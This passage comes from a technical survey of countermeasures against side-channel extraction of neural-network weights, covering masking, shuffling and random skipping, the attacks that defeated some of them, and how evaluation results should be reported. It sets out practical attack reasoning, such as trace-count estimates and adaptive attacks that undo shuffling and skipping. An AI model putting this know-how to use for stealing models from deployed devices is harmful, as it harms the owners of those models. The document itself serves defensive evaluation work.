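Masking a value by subtracting a random number works in ciphers because their arithmetic wraps around, but ordinary subtraction produces a sign. If a pixel value a is 200 and r is a random number from 0 to 255, a − r is positive about 78% of the time. With a weight of −1, the device flips the sign, so the share is negative about 78% of the time. An attacker who knows the pixel could learn the weight from the sign bit. The team therefore built the sign-bit circuit from logic designed to draw the same power regardless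 of the data, which is a form of hiding.

The design was tested by measuring the same circuit with its random-number generator off and then on. Without random numbers the masks are constant and protect nothing, so an attack should succeed. If it fails, the equipment or the analysis is faulty, and a later failure against the masked version is not evidence that the masking works.

A correlation attack succeeded after 200 traces with the generator off, but failed after 100,000 with it on. With the generator still on, a second-order attack on the activation function succeeded after about 3,700 traces. The team reasonably presents this as evidence that 100,000 traces were enough for the first-order test. It also shows that an attacker who squares the readings needs only about 18 times as many traces as an attacker facing no masking. The hidden sign bit became visible after about 40,000 traces.

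The comparison with 200 traces overstates the benefit of masking for part of the circuit. The team doesn't say which operation proved vulnerable after 200 traces, and elsewhere in the paper, an attack on the unprotected design's adders needed about 45,000 to reach their confidence threshold. For the adders, 100,000 traces may have been only about twice what an attack on an unprotected version needs.

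Detecting leakage with masking turned off shows only that the setup can detect large leaks, and a faulty mask may leave a very small one. Switching off an on-chip random-number generator probably also removes some electrical noise, which makes the unmasked leakage slightly easier to detect.

### Masking every operation

The sign bit was the only part of MaskedNet that relied on hiding. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *BoMaNet*, removed this exception by splitting every number bit by bit with XOR and rebuilding addition from XOR and AND gates. XOR is easy to mask because the circuit can process each share separately. An AND gate has to combine shares of different inputs:

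ab = (a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The design uses a gate proposed by Trichina, which starts with a fresh random bit and adds the four products to it in turn, so that every intermediate result stays masked. This works on paper, but a glitch can undo it. If the random bit arrives late, the gate briefly computes

a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b

Whenever a₀ is 1, the wire then carries the secret bit b itself. The team put registers between the steps to hold each signal until the next clock edge.

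They also replaced correlation attacks with fixed-versus-random t-tests. With the generator off, t exceeded 4.5 throughout the inference. With it on, t stayed within the threshold up to 2 million traces, except for a stretch near the beginning.

Dubey and colleagues attribute the exception to the inputs. The hardware loads an unmasked pixel every 101 cycles during the first layer, and a test that compares fixed with random images will detect those loads even if no weight leaks. This explanation is plausible, but it means the test can't show whether a weight also leaks during the same period, which is part of the layer that attackers usually target.

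This gap is more worrying because of a small circuit in the first layer, which chooses between the pixel and its negative according to the weight and masks the result. The team built this circuit from a single lookup table, the basic logic block of an FPGA, and assumed that the table's output changes in one step.

Dubey and colleagues' own later experiment casts doubt on that assumption. In their extended 2021 study, they saved area by packing each masked AND gate into one lookup table without the registers. This is the smaller design whose adder began to leak at around 270,000 traces, and the team attributes the leakage to glitches inside the lookup tables. The result doesn't prove that the first-layer circuit leaks, since that circuit computes something simpler, but the 2-million-trace test couldn't have settled whether it does.

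The failed variant is also useful as a control. It shows that the t-test can detect a subtle flaw in a circuit whose masks are switched on, which is much closer to what an evaluator is looking for than a circuit with no masks. It also indicates how many traces are needed to detect such a flaw. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, a leak that reaches 4.5 at 270,000 traces would reach only about 2.7 at the 100,000 used in MaskedNet, and so would have gone undetected there.

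### Why the second-order leak mattered

A two-share design should leak at second order, but Dubey and colleagues found no such leakage in the full BoMaNet circuit after a million traces, so they checked their setup. They then tested 32 isolated AND gates with 500,000 traces and found second-order leakage but no first-order leakage.

According to the table of share pairs, a correctly masked circuit should produce this result. If neither test had found leakage, the measurement might have been too noisy, and if both had, the masking would have been faulty.

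The only check that the measurements can detect leakage from the whole circuit was done with the random-number generator off, when leakage is much easier to detect. MaskedNet's second-order test was a stronger check of sensitivity because the team ran it on the complete design.

The t-test threshold limits false alarms but doesn't give the chance of missing a leak, so it doesn't support Dubey and colleagues' claim that a t value within the threshold implies no leakage "with up to 99.99% confidence". By Whitnall and Oswald's formula, a test with 2 million traces has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of about 0.007, so it is sensitive but could miss smaller effects.

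### Area and running time

The group's four designs differ greatly in cost. Flip-flops are one-bit memories, and each figure compares a masked design with its own unprotected version.

| Design | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.7× | 1.8× | 2.3× |
| BoMaNet | 5.4× | 6.8× | 1.03× |
| 2021 study, faster adder | 4.8× | 6.7× | 1.03× |
| ModuloNET | 3.1× | 4.5× | 1.00× |

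MaskedNet's abstract gives 2.8× for latency and 2.3× for area, but these figures don't match the paper's own table and appear to be swapped. *BlackJack* repeats the 2.8× latency figure. MaskedNet's unprotected circuit also has 11 times as many lookup tables as BoMaNet's, because it does many additions in parallel.

BoMaNet loses almost no speed even though one masked addition takes 100 cycles, because the adder works on 101 neurons in rotation instead of waiting for each result. The storage for their partial sums accounts for about two thirds of the extra lookup tables, far more than the masked adder itself. The 2021 study saved area mainly by shortening the addition to about 30 cycles, which left fewer sums to store.

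Area and cycle counts don't measure energy use, which matters for a battery-powered sensor. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* lists another masked design that needed 64% more area but 5.5 times the energy.

### Changing the network to suit the mask

Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) addressed the sign problem in *ModuloNET* by changing the network instead of the circuit. They trained networks whose sums wrap around, like the earlier example that stored 13 as 200 and 69. Each share is then equally likely to take any value, whatever the secret, and masking an addition requires only a second small adder. The network correctly classified 98.77% of handwritten digits and 87.83% of small colour photographs, compared with 99.04% and 88.60% for a comparable network with ordinary arithmetic.

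The team proved their masked components secure against an attacker who also sees glitches. The proof assumes that reading one wire reveals every signal that feeds into it, back to the last register.

They also tested the early part of BoMaNet's computation, using a version that reads and masks all the pixels in advance so that the first layer never handles an unmasked pixel. With the random number generator on, the t-statistic stayed within the threshold there too. This result addresses the early leakage much better than attributing it to the inputs does, although the circuit tested differs slightly from the one that masks pixels as it goes.

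The main test used a million traces in each of two groups. To make this practical, they cut the hidden layers from 1,024 neurons to 64, which reduced the computing time from about 45 days to less than one. They argue that the smaller network is representative because the hardware computes one neuron at a time. This argument is fair for the arithmetic, which is the same for every neuron. A further test with 10 million traces, on a short window chosen at random, also found no first-order leakage.

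Two years later, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues found exploitable first-order leakage when they raised the chip's temperature while the masked network processed alternating inputs (*Bake It Till You Make It*, 2024). They reached a similar conclusion using an external heater. They point to the assumption that shares leak independently, which may no longer hold in practice. ModuloNET's proof covers glitches but not heat, and a fixed-versus-random test at ordinary temperatures might not reveal the effect. Masking results therefore need to state the operating conditions as well as the trace count.

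### Masking in software

The designs described so far need custom hardware. Athanasiou and colleagues wrote a masked library in C for ordinary processors and tested it on a Cortex-M4. The library represents weights as whole numbers with an implied decimal point, because splitting floating-point numbers into shares loses precision.

The team measured a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, chosen to keep the traces short while still using every basic operation. The network leaked clearly at 100,000 traces when the masks were constant. With random masks and a million traces, it passed a first-order test but showed second-order leakage. Dubey and colleagues found the same pattern in their isolated gates, whereas this result came from a complete, though tiny, inference.

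A separate computer split the inputs and weights into shares and sent them to the board along with all the random numbers, so the random number generator added no noise to either measurement. But the board also never handled an unmasked weight, and the test doesn't cover storing and refreshing the shares, which a finished product would have to do itself.

Generating random numbers was the main source of overhead. On a desktop processor, the straightforward masked version of a network with fully connected layers took roughly 30 times as long as the unmasked one. The team then reused one random number for all the weights in a layer, which reduced the slowdown to about 5.5 times. For convolutional networks, the slowdown was 2 to 3.5 times. The version with reuse also passed the first-order test at a million traces. However, reuse puts the same mask at many more points in the trace, which might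 help an attacker who combines points. The team reports no second-order test of this version.

The result may not hold on faster processors. In *Masking Out of Order*, Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) measured masked cryptographic software on processors that rearrange instructions to save time, and found that these processors violate the execution model on which masking proofs rely. The Cortex-M4 executes instructions in order, so passing a test on it is little evidence that masking would work on the larger processor in a phone.

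### Random weights on an edge TPU

Designers cannot add custom gates to commercial accelerators or control their individual instructions. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs neural networks. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and the device picks one of each at random for every inference.

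Each version of a layer here is a set of working weights, so this is not masking in the strict sense, where a single share reveals nothing about the masked weight. According to the team's own analysis, the average difference between the two groups of traces stays the same, and only the variation around it grows. The defence therefore works like added noise. Because the team trained every combination of versions to work, an attacker who recovered any one version of each layer would have a usable network.

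One test used a two-layer network for handwritten digits, with two versions of each layer and 100,000 electromagnetic traces. The highest t value in the second layer fell from 312 to 101, and an evaluator would need about nine and a half times as many traces to get back to 312. In the first layer, the highest t value fell only from 155 to 152. The team attributes the small size of this drop to leakage of the inputs, which the defence doesn't protect.

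With eight versions, trained to differ much more, most t values in the second layer fell below 4.5, although the peak remained slightly above. The first layer peaked at 42. But this test used only 20,000 traces, and using five times as many would multiply the t value of any real leak by about 2.2. A t value of 3 would then reach 6.7 and fail the test. The improvement is still large, since the unprotected second layer would have peaked at around 140 with 20,000 traces.

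The defence made inference 2.6 to 5.6 times slower across the networks the team tested and reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. It may be the only protection available for a product already on the market.

### The attackers these tests assumed

| Study | What the attacker knows and controls | Most traces in a first-order test | Profiled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Knows the inputs and the hardware design | 100,000 | Left as an open problem |
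| BoMaNet and 2021 study | Chooses inputs, sees outputs, knows every gate | 2 million | Not tried |
| ModuloNET | Chooses inputs, knows the architecture | 2 million; 10 million for a short window | Excluded from the threat model |
| Athanasiou and colleagues | Chooses inputs, sees outputs, knows the algorithm but not the exact code | 1 million | Not tried |
| Kurian and colleagues | Chooses inputs, knows the architecture but not the chip's internal design | 100,000 | Not part of the threat model |

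Apart from MaskedNet, these studies evaluated their defences with t-tests and did not try to extract weights from the protected device. A t-test needs no profile, but a clean first-order result still limits what a profiled attacker can learn from the average at any single point. It does not limit what that attacker can learn by combining points, and two-share masking is weakest against this kind of attack.

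ANSSI's masked AES software appeared not to leak in preliminary tests, but a profiled attacker with the source code and known random numbers did find leakage. The two kinds of evaluation can therefore give very different results. The researchers who built the masked neural networks could have tried a similar attack, because they had the designs and weights and controlled the random-number generator.

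## How shuffling and random skipping have been tested

A correctly masked device passes a first-order test however many traces the evaluator records. Shuffling and random skipping leave the leakage in place and only make it harder to find. A good test should detect it with enough traces, so a pass may only mean that the evaluator stopped too early. A more useful measure is how many traces and how much ingenuity an attack takes. An attacker who learns which random choices the device made during each inference can undo them and attack the device as if it were unprotected. The result of an evaluation therefore depends on how hard the evaluator tried to learn those choices.

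### Counting traces instead of orders

*BlackJack* proposes a shuffling unit inside the processor that divides the steps of a loop into groups, normally 16, and randomly picks which group supplies the next step. The steps within each group keep their usual order, which saves chip area but allows fewer orders overall. Ten steps in two groups of five can run in 252 orders, compared with 3.6 million for a full shuffle.

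The researchers claim an attack would take centuries. They assume the attacker needs one trace for every possible order. A fully shuffled neuron with 64 weights has about 10⁸⁹ orders, and recording that many traces at 1,000 a second would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years.

This greatly overestimates the effort. The attacker only needs enough traces in which the targeted multiplication happens at the moment under study, not a trace of every order. With 64 multiplications in random order, this happens in one trace in 64. The correlation becomes 64 times smaller, and the number of traces needed grows with the square of that factor, to 4,096 times as many. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) also describes the growth as quadratic. The BlackJack team needed 100 traces to attack the unprotected network, so the estimate for the shuffled neuron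 is about 410,000 traces, which would take seven minutes to record at their speed.

An analyst can succeed with even fewer traces by adding up the readings from all the moments at which the operation might have happened, as Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues explain in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (2012). The number of traces needed then grows only in proportion to the number of positions, which gives 6,400 for the same neuron.

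Shuffling protects larger layers much more. One of the BlackJack test networks has a layer of 128 neurons with 768 weights each, or 98,304 multiplications. If the device shuffled them all evenly, the simple attack would take about 31 years at 1,000 traces a second, while the attack that adds up readings would take less than three hours. These figures are idealised, and nobody could record such a long computation at that rate. Still, the estimate depends heavily on the attack, and both times are far shorter than 10⁷⁸ years.

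The BlackJack experiment can't show which estimate is closer. The researchers measured the power draw of a Cortex-M0+ while it processed 16 weights in an order calculated beforehand. Without shuffling, the correct weights stood out after 30 traces. With full shuffling, they didn't stand out after 200 traces or, according to a footnote, after 1,000. Even the simple attack would need about 7,700 traces by the quadratic estimate. The test therefore used too few traces for that attack to be expected to work, and a weak shuffle would probably have passed it too.

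The overhead figures are much better supported. Across seven networks, the hardware unit slowed inference by an average of 0.56%, compared with 101% for shuffling in software. The unit increased the chip's area by 2.46% and its power draw by 3.28%.

### The random order as a secret

The number of possible orders matters once the attacker can learn something about the order. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues compared two ways to shuffle the 16 identical operations in a round of AES. One starts at a random operation and continues in sequence, which gives 16 possible orders. The other is a full shuffle, which gives about 21 trillion. The two are equally hard to attack for someone who knows nothing about the order, because any given operation comes first in one run out of 16 with either method.

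However, the device has to store the order and look up each position in it, and these steps leak too. The random-start version has only 16 possible orders, so an attacker can check how well each one fits all the leakage in a trace. On an 8-bit microcontroller, a profiled attack that did this broke the random-start version as easily as unprotected AES. The full shuffle was harder to break. Adding up the readings, then the usual way to evaluate shuffling, rarely succeeded with up to 1,000 traces, so an evaluator who tried only that would have badly overrated the random-start version.

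The accelerator by Dubey and colleagues also randomises only the starting point, so an attacker could check every possible order in the same way.

Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues also found that the chip's registers leaked slightly differently from one another, so the traces gave clues about which operation was running, in addition to any leakage when the device looked up the order. They say shuffling can amplify noise but never create it, so it may add little protection to a device with very little noise of its own.

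Software shuffling for neural networks can leak information through the shuffling routine itself. Brosch and colleagues estimated in 2022 that an attack on a small shuffled network, with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, would take about 47 million measurements, but this applied only to an attacker who ignored the shuffling routine. Their software used the Fisher–Yates algorithm, the standard way to shuffle a list, which swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one. To choose that entry, the program divides a random number and keeps the remainder. The BlackJack team found that on a processor without a hardware divider, both the time and the power draw of this division depend on the numbers. A classifier trained on traces of the division identified the random number from a single trace with 100% accuracy. The team concluded that this kind of software shuffling added no security.

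*Make Shuffling Great Again* proposes a repair that works on ordinary microcontrollers. It masks the remainder calculation and replaces the step that would have revealed the result with one that needs no division. The researchers tested it on a Cortex-M4 running a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Their attacker had no profile but knew the architecture and chose the inputs. Without shuffling, a correlation attack recovered the first weight with a few hundred traces. With shuffling, it recovered only the sign, even with 50,000 traces.

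This is better evidence than the BlackJack test. Shuffling seven multiplications should raise the number of traces an attack needs about 49-fold, so an attack that needed 300 without shuffling would need roughly 15,000, and the team collected over three times that many. But correlations caused by chance shrink as the number of traces grows, and the correlations for wrong values stayed stable. The wrong values may have matched something real in the traces, such as the device handling the input. If so, more traces would not have made this attack succeed, though a different attack might have worked.

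*Make Shuffling Great Again* tested an attack on the weight, but it supports the secrecy of the order only with a written argument. The researchers did not repeat the BlackJack attack on their new routine. Their argument covers how the device calculates each position, but not how it then uses that position to swap entries and fetch inputs, and these kinds of steps can leak.

They also considered an attacker who tries every possible value of the secret numbers used for masking. A layer with 20 inputs has about 2⁴⁵ combinations, which would take about a million years to try at one second each. By the same formula, the seven-input layer in their experiment has only 192, which would take about three minutes. The protection therefore depends heavily on the size of the layer.

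The protected shuffle slowed inference by 4% to 10% compared with no shuffling, whereas the slowdown in the BlackJack study was 101%. Two differences probably explain much of this gap. The new routine creates one order per layer and uses it for every neuron, while the software in the BlackJack study reshuffled for each neuron. The multiplications on the Cortex-M4 were also slow, so shuffling took up a smaller share of the total time.

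### A million traces against PermuteV

Narkthong and Xu built shuffling into PermuteV, a RISC-V processor they ran on an FPGA. PermuteV starts each loop at a random step and shuffles the steps within blocks of four or eight. They recorded a million electromagnetic traces of a calculation with 16 weights, the length at which they expected their design to be weakest. Without protection, recovering each weight took between 22 and about 1,100 traces. With shuffling, an attacker who was given the earlier weights recovered ten of the 16 weights when the block size was four, and four weights when it was eight. An attacker who had to find the weights in sequence recovered only the first.

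The quadratic rule can be checked against the attack on the first weight, which needed 213 traces without shuffling. Under the rule, blocks of four should require 16² times as many, or about 54,500, and the attack needed 50,000. With blocks of eight, however, it needed only 5,238, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The attack predicts the running total after each step. Shuffling doesn't change the final total, so an attacker who knows the other 15 weights can still use it to look for the last one. The attack recovered that weight after 1,129 traces with blocks of four and 2,159 with blocks of eight. With blocks of eight, it also recovered the eighth weight. In one inference out of 16, the loop starts in its usual place, and the total after the first block is then the same as without shuffling.

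When Narkthong and Xu tested longer loops, of up to 64 steps, the attack recovered fewer weights. Most layers have loops of several hundred steps, so the design should protect weights better in practice than in the 16-weight test, at least against this attack. But the attack ignored the shuffling, so the results, even with a million traces, don't show what an attacker who accounted for the shuffling could recover with fewer traces.

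| | *BlackJack* | *Make Shuffling Great Again* | Narkthong and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Cortex-M0+, power; shuffled order calculated in advance | Cortex-M4, power | RISC-V processor on an FPGA, electromagnetic |
| Attack on the weights | Unprofiled correlation | Unprofiled correlation | Unprofiled correlation, with and without the earlier weights |
| Traces without shuffling | 30 to 100 | A few hundred | 22 to about 1,100 per weight |
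| Most traces with shuffling | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Result with shuffling | No useful weights | Only the sign | 10 or 4 of 16 weights if given the earlier ones, otherwise 1 |
| Overhead | 0.56% time, 2.46% area, 3.28% power | 4% to 10% time | 4.1% or 6.4% more lookup tables |

Narkthong and Xu expect almost no slowdown because their design adds no instructions inside the loop. An earlier processor, *ShuffleV* (2025), shuffles individual instructions and needs no software changes, but according to Narkthong and Xu it makes programs 13.7% to 41.8% slower.

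### MACPruning and its exponential estimate

Random skipping may protect better than shuffling because it keeps some of the information out of the trace entirely. In *MACPruning*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2025) proposed a version for image classifiers. For each inference, the device skips the multiplications for a randomly chosen part of the image. To limit the loss of accuracy, a refined version always processes the most important pixels, which the designers identify by training.

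Skipping disturbs an attack in two ways. The targeted multiplication may not happen, and if it does, it comes earlier or later depending on how many others the device skipped first. If the device carries out each multiplication with probability p, Ding and colleagues calculate that attacking the j-th weight takes R times as many traces as before, where

R = 1 / (p² × m^(2(j−1)))

and m is the larger of p and 1 − p. With p at one half, R is 4ʲ. The fifth weight would need about 1,000 times as many traces and the tenth about a million times as many. Ding and colleagues regarded an R of 1,000 as sufficient, because an attack that once took 1,000 traces would then take a million.

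The formula was checked with electromagnetic measurements of a Cortex-M4, averaged over 20 runs of 100,000 traces each. At the moment when each multiplication leaked most, the signal weakened about as much as the formula predicts. This supports the formula for an attacker who looks at one fixed moment, but the experiment didn't test whether someone could extract the weights by other means.

On MobileNetV2, the refined version added only 0.61% to the running time and lowered accuracy by only 1.72% of its original value. MACPruning protects only the first layer, on the grounds that an attacker needs that layer's outputs to attack the next one. However, if an attack on the first layer succeeds, the later layers have no protection.

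Ding and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about MACPruning and can combine all the sequences of operations that might have led to the same moment. They regarded this attack as theoretical and calculated a limit on what it could achieve. With p at one half, R would not pass 1,000 until the 160th weight, which would expose 18.6% of the 864 weights in MobileNetV2's first layer. They judged this harmless because a useful copy would need about 70%.

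In this second calculation, R no longer grows exponentially. For p = ½, their formula gives an R of roughly 6.3 × j, so even the last of the 864 weights would take only about 5,400 times as many traces as it would without the countermeasure. An attack that needed 1,000 traces would then need 5.4 million. The favourable verdict therefore depended on a limit of a million traces, a number that Narkthong and Xu collected for a single experiment.

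Ding and colleagues presented this result as a limit on any adaptive attack, but the calculation assumes that the attacker can't tell from a trace which multiplications the device skipped.

### Double Strike and the revised verdict

That assumption failed in the tests by Casalino and colleagues. Before each multiplication, the program checks whether the pixel is important and, if it isn't, whether to skip it. Each path the program can take leaves a stretch of trace with a different length and shape. An attacker can therefore tell from the trace what the countermeasure did during that inference and compensate for it.

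The overhead calculation in the original paper gives a clue to this problem. For the simpler version of the design, Ding and colleagues count 12 clock cycles for a multiplication that the device carries out and one for a multiplication that it skips. Skipping therefore saves time, but the difference in duration also makes the skip visible.

Casalino and colleagues adopted the original threat model and measured a small network on a Cortex-M4. They targeted seven weights in each of five neurons. Five of the seven were important, and the other two were unimportant and skipped half the time. The table shows how many weights they recovered within 50,000 traces.

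| Test | Weights recovered |
|---|---|
| Countermeasure off | 34 of 35 |
| Countermeasure on, standard attack | 3 of 25 important weights |
| Countermeasure on, attack adapted to it | 24 of 25 important weights and all 10 unimportant ones |

The standard attack's results match the original analysis. The three weights it recovered were in the first neuron, where only one random decision came before them, so the timing of their operations had hardly shifted. An evaluator who ran only this attack would have concluded that MACPruning works.

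The adapted attack used the same traces as the standard one, so the rise from three important weights recovered to 24 came entirely from the analysis. Counting both kinds of weight, the adapted attack recovered 34 of 35, and the one it missed was also the only one missed with the countermeasure off.

Casalino and colleagues unexpectedly recovered the unimportant weights, which leaked during the next multiplication. The device never skipped that multiplication because the next weight was important. This leakage depends on the processor and on how the important pixels are arranged. When several unimportant weights come in a row, the researchers calculate that the number of traces needed to recover the first doubles with each unimportant weight that follows it.

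The study has several limits. The team attacked its own version of the program. The original might produce less distinct patterns, although its published description also contains a conditional check before every multiplication. The team gave the attack the correct values of the earlier weights. The network's first layer had only 160 weights, and the team attacked 35 of them. They chose the important pixels at random instead of training the network to find them. They measured power on a board running at 7.37 MHz, while Ding and colleagues had measured electromagnetic emission at 168 MHz. Individual operations might be harder to recognise at the higher speed.

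These limits leave open how quickly an attacker could steal a full-sized network. They matter less for judging the countermeasure, because its claimed benefit was an exponential increase in the number of traces an attacker needs, and in this implementation that increase disappeared once the attack accounted for the skipping.

Casalino and colleagues also argue that removing the branches would not make the design secure. A skipped multiplication would still look different from one that the device carries out, and an attacker could pick out the important ones because the device never skips them. The argument is plausible, but they did not build or measure a version without branches. A designer could try to disguise the gaps with dummy multiplications, but would lose the time that skipping saves. The dummies would also have to look like real multiplications in the traces, or an attacker could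 remove them.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker studies how a countermeasure works and designs an attack around it. The classifier that recovered the shuffled order in the BlackJack study and the profiled attack on random starting points were both adaptive. Like Double Strike, both overturned an earlier favourable evaluation. In each case, the earlier evaluator had tested the countermeasure against a needlessly weak attacker, using a method designed for devices without that defence.

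No evaluator can try every adapted attack. A countermeasure that withstands ten may still fail against an eleventh, so there is no natural point at which to stop testing, and laboratories have deadlines and budgets. Ding and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by calculating a limit for all adaptive attackers at once, but such a limit covers only attackers who fit its assumptions. Theirs excluded an attacker who could see the skipping directly.

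Adaptive testing can't prove a hiding countermeasure secure, but that doesn't justify testing only the standard attack, because some adaptations are much more obvious than others. Shuffling and skipping both depend on keeping certain random choices secret, so the first thing to try is learning those choices from the traces. This doesn't require a complete attack on the weights. In the laboratory, evaluators can record the device's choices, train a classifier on part of the traces and measure how often it identifies the choices in the rest. A high score is clear evidence that the choices leak, while a low score is weaker evidence that they don't, since a better classifier might do better. Even then, the test addresses the countermeasure's main assumption, that the choices stay secret.

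The BlackJack team came closest to checking whether their own design leaks the shuffled order. They analysed the circuit description of the shuffling unit with a formal verification tool, which found no leakage. They did not test whether the order leaks when the processor uses it to fetch weights and inputs. *Make Shuffling Great Again* offers only a written argument that the order stays secret, and Narkthong and Xu tested only whether an attacker could recover the weights.

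## What an evaluation report should state

Others found most of the known weaknesses in published evaluations because the researchers had described their work in enough detail to check. Doubts remain where details were missing. For example, Casalino and colleagues had to rebuild MACPruning from its written description, so the original program might have held up better.

### What to include

Little advice on reporting has been published, but Whitnall and Oswald end their critique of ISO/IEC 17825 with recommendations for leakage tests. They ask evaluators to choose acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, justify both, and publish them with the smallest effect the test could detect. An overall false-positive rate of 5% means that five in every 100 secure devices will fail by chance. They also want evaluators to warn readers that an attack may need far fewer traces than the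 test, and to explain what the test didn't cover.

In software testing, coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. For side channels, Whitnall and Oswald ask whether the evaluator tested every intermediate value, every form of leakage, every point or combination of points in the trace, and every side channel. They also ask how much of the input space the evaluator sampled, which is always a tiny fraction. AES with a 128-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and plaintext, and there are 2⁶²⁷² possible 28 × 28 images with 8-bit pixels, not counting variations in the model's weights. Evaluators have to assume that untested inputs behave like the tested ones, so they should describe the inputs they tested.

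The smallest detectable effect also depends on how many leaks there are. Whitnall and Oswald consider a trace with 1,400 points, 30 of which leak with a standardised effect of 0.04. At a false-positive rate of 5% per point, an evaluator needs about 32,500 traces for a 95% chance of detecting one particular leak, but only about 1,100 for the same chance of detecting at least one of the 30. For protected software with a single leak of the same size among 100,000 points, they calculate that 110,000 traces are needed after correcting for the number of points. A countermeasure that removes most leaks therefore makes the rest harder to find, and an evaluator who reuses the trace count from the unprotected version may miss them.

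This advice doesn't cover profiling, repeated attacks, overhead or released data. Sanjaya and colleagues classify power side-channel research by application, platform, trace collection method, power model, analysis method and type of countermeasure. A report should state all six, but two studies can match on every one and still differ in how many boards or traces they used. Most of the remaining items in this table come from cases where a missing detail changed, or could have changed, the verdict.

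| Item | What to state | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | What the attacker wants, knows, controls and can measure, plus any extra help in the experiment | An attack on PermuteV recovered ten weights when given the earlier ones, and one otherwise |
| Profiling | Number of traces and devices, and whether the target was one of them | Changing both board and key made one attack on AES about 20 times harder |
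| Setup | Chip, clock, compiler settings, probe position, sampling rate, gain, trigger, order of measurement, temperature | One masked network leaked when researchers heated the chip |
| Part measured | Which layers, neurons and weights, and what share of the network they make up | Later layers may run different code |
| Trace counts | Separate numbers for profiling and for the target | An attack with 171 traces from the target may have used 50,000 for its profile |
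| Repetitions | Number of attacks, and whether each had new traces, weights or boards | An attack that works 55% of the time succeeds in five out of five attempts about once in 20 |
| Control | A version that must leak, measured in the same way | Without one, a pass may only mean that the equipment was too noisy |
| Smallest effect | Its size, the chance of detecting it, the false-positive rate and the number of points tested | A device can pass a t-test with 50,000 traces and fall to an attack with 10,000 |
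| Overhead | Time, area, energy, memory and lost accuracy, compared with the same design without protection | *MaskedNet*'s abstract and table disagree about area and running time |
| Code and traces | Where to get them, or why they are not available | Others can then try attacks that the evaluator didn't think of |

The control should resemble the fault the evaluator is looking for. For masking, the control should include a design with one deliberate flaw, not just one with its random numbers switched off. For shuffling or skipping, the evaluator needs to run the same attack with the countermeasure off, then turn the countermeasure on and run an attack adapted to it.

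### How to word a negative result

Dubey and colleagues write that a t value between −4.5 and 4.5 implies that the traces leak no information about the data "with up to 99.99% confidence". In the caption to their main result, they make the stronger claim that the masked design is "secure with 99.99% confidence". They also state there that the t values are always below the threshold, although in the text they mention an exception near the start of the inference.

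The percentage comes from the false-positive rate. If nothing leaks at some point in the trace, t will stay within the threshold there more than 99.99% of the time. Dubey and colleagues turn this around and conclude that if t stays within the threshold, there is a 99.99% chance that nothing leaks. To see why that doesn't follow, suppose that a point does leak, but with an effect of only 0.001. With 2 million traces, the expected t value is

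0.001 × √2,000,000 / 2 ≈ 0.7

Random variation would have to add another 3.8 to reach the threshold, which happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, so the leaking point almost always passes too. If half of all designs had this leak and half had none, almost exactly half of those that passed would still have it, so a pass is almost no evidence that a leak this small is absent.

The figure also applies only to a single point, and each trace had about 15 million. If the points were independent, a device with no leaks would cross the threshold about 100 times on average.

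Dubey and colleagues found no second-order leakage in 10 million traces of a single masked AND gate, although a gate with two shares must have some. By their wording, this result would have shown with 99.99% confidence that the gate had no such leakage, so it is a counterexample to that wording. They correctly attributed the result to the weak signal.

A failure to reject the null hypothesis supports a weaker sentence, which for this experiment could read:

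> A first-order t-test on 2 million traces of the complete inference compared one fixed image with random images. At a threshold of 4.5, it detected leakage only near the start of the first layer. At any one point, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.0075 standard deviations and could easily have missed smaller ones.

An abstract can give a shorter version, such as "no first-order leakage detected with 2 million traces, except near the start". Readers will understand from "detected" that a longer test might find more, whereas "secure" suggests that there is nothing left to find. As Mikulec and colleagues write, failure to reject a hypothesis "does not imply that it is true".

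A report of a failed attack should also state which attack was tried and how many traces it used. "Shuffling prevents weight extraction" is a much broader claim than "a correlation attack that ignored the shuffling recovered no weights with 1,000 traces". Ideally, the report would also estimate how many traces the attack should have needed, which is about 7,700 for the *BlackJack* experiment.

### Three papers from 2026

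The next table checks three recent papers against the list. Two present attacks and one proposes a leakage test, so some items matter more for some papers than for others. Several people worked on both of the last two papers, and the three are not a representative sample of the field.

| Item | Casalino and colleagues, *Double Strike* | Mikulec and colleagues, Anderson–Darling test | Fillo and colleagues, *Guess My Weight* |
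|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Full threat model; supplying the earlier weights is stated | Chosen inputs and range of weights stated; no full threat model | Full threat model; range of weights stated |
| Profiling | None listed | None | 50,000 traces from the same board as the target, stated |
| Setup | Detailed, including compiler version | Detailed, including order of measurement | Detailed, including how the chip does its arithmetic |
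| Part measured | 35 of 160 first-layer weights | One neuron; attack on one weight | One weight |
| Traces from the target | 50,000 per experiment | 25,000 per group; 50,000 for the attack | Up to 5,000 |
| Repetitions | Five sets of traces, same weights | Four test settings; ten reorderings of one set for the attack | 100 random selections from one set |
| Control | Countermeasure off, and standard attack with it on | No test with shuffling off | No countermeasure to switch off |
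| Smallest effect | Not needed for the successful attack | False-positive rate per point only | Not needed for the successful attack |
| Overhead | Not given | Not given | No countermeasure |
| Code and traces | Both released | None mentioned | None mentioned |

*Double Strike* does best on controls and openness. Casalino and colleagues used the same images with the countermeasure off and on, so differences between images can't explain the result. They also released their reconstruction of MACPruning, which lets Ding and colleagues compare it with the original. Overhead figures would have made that comparison easier, since a reconstruction much slower than the original would be a less convincing substitute.

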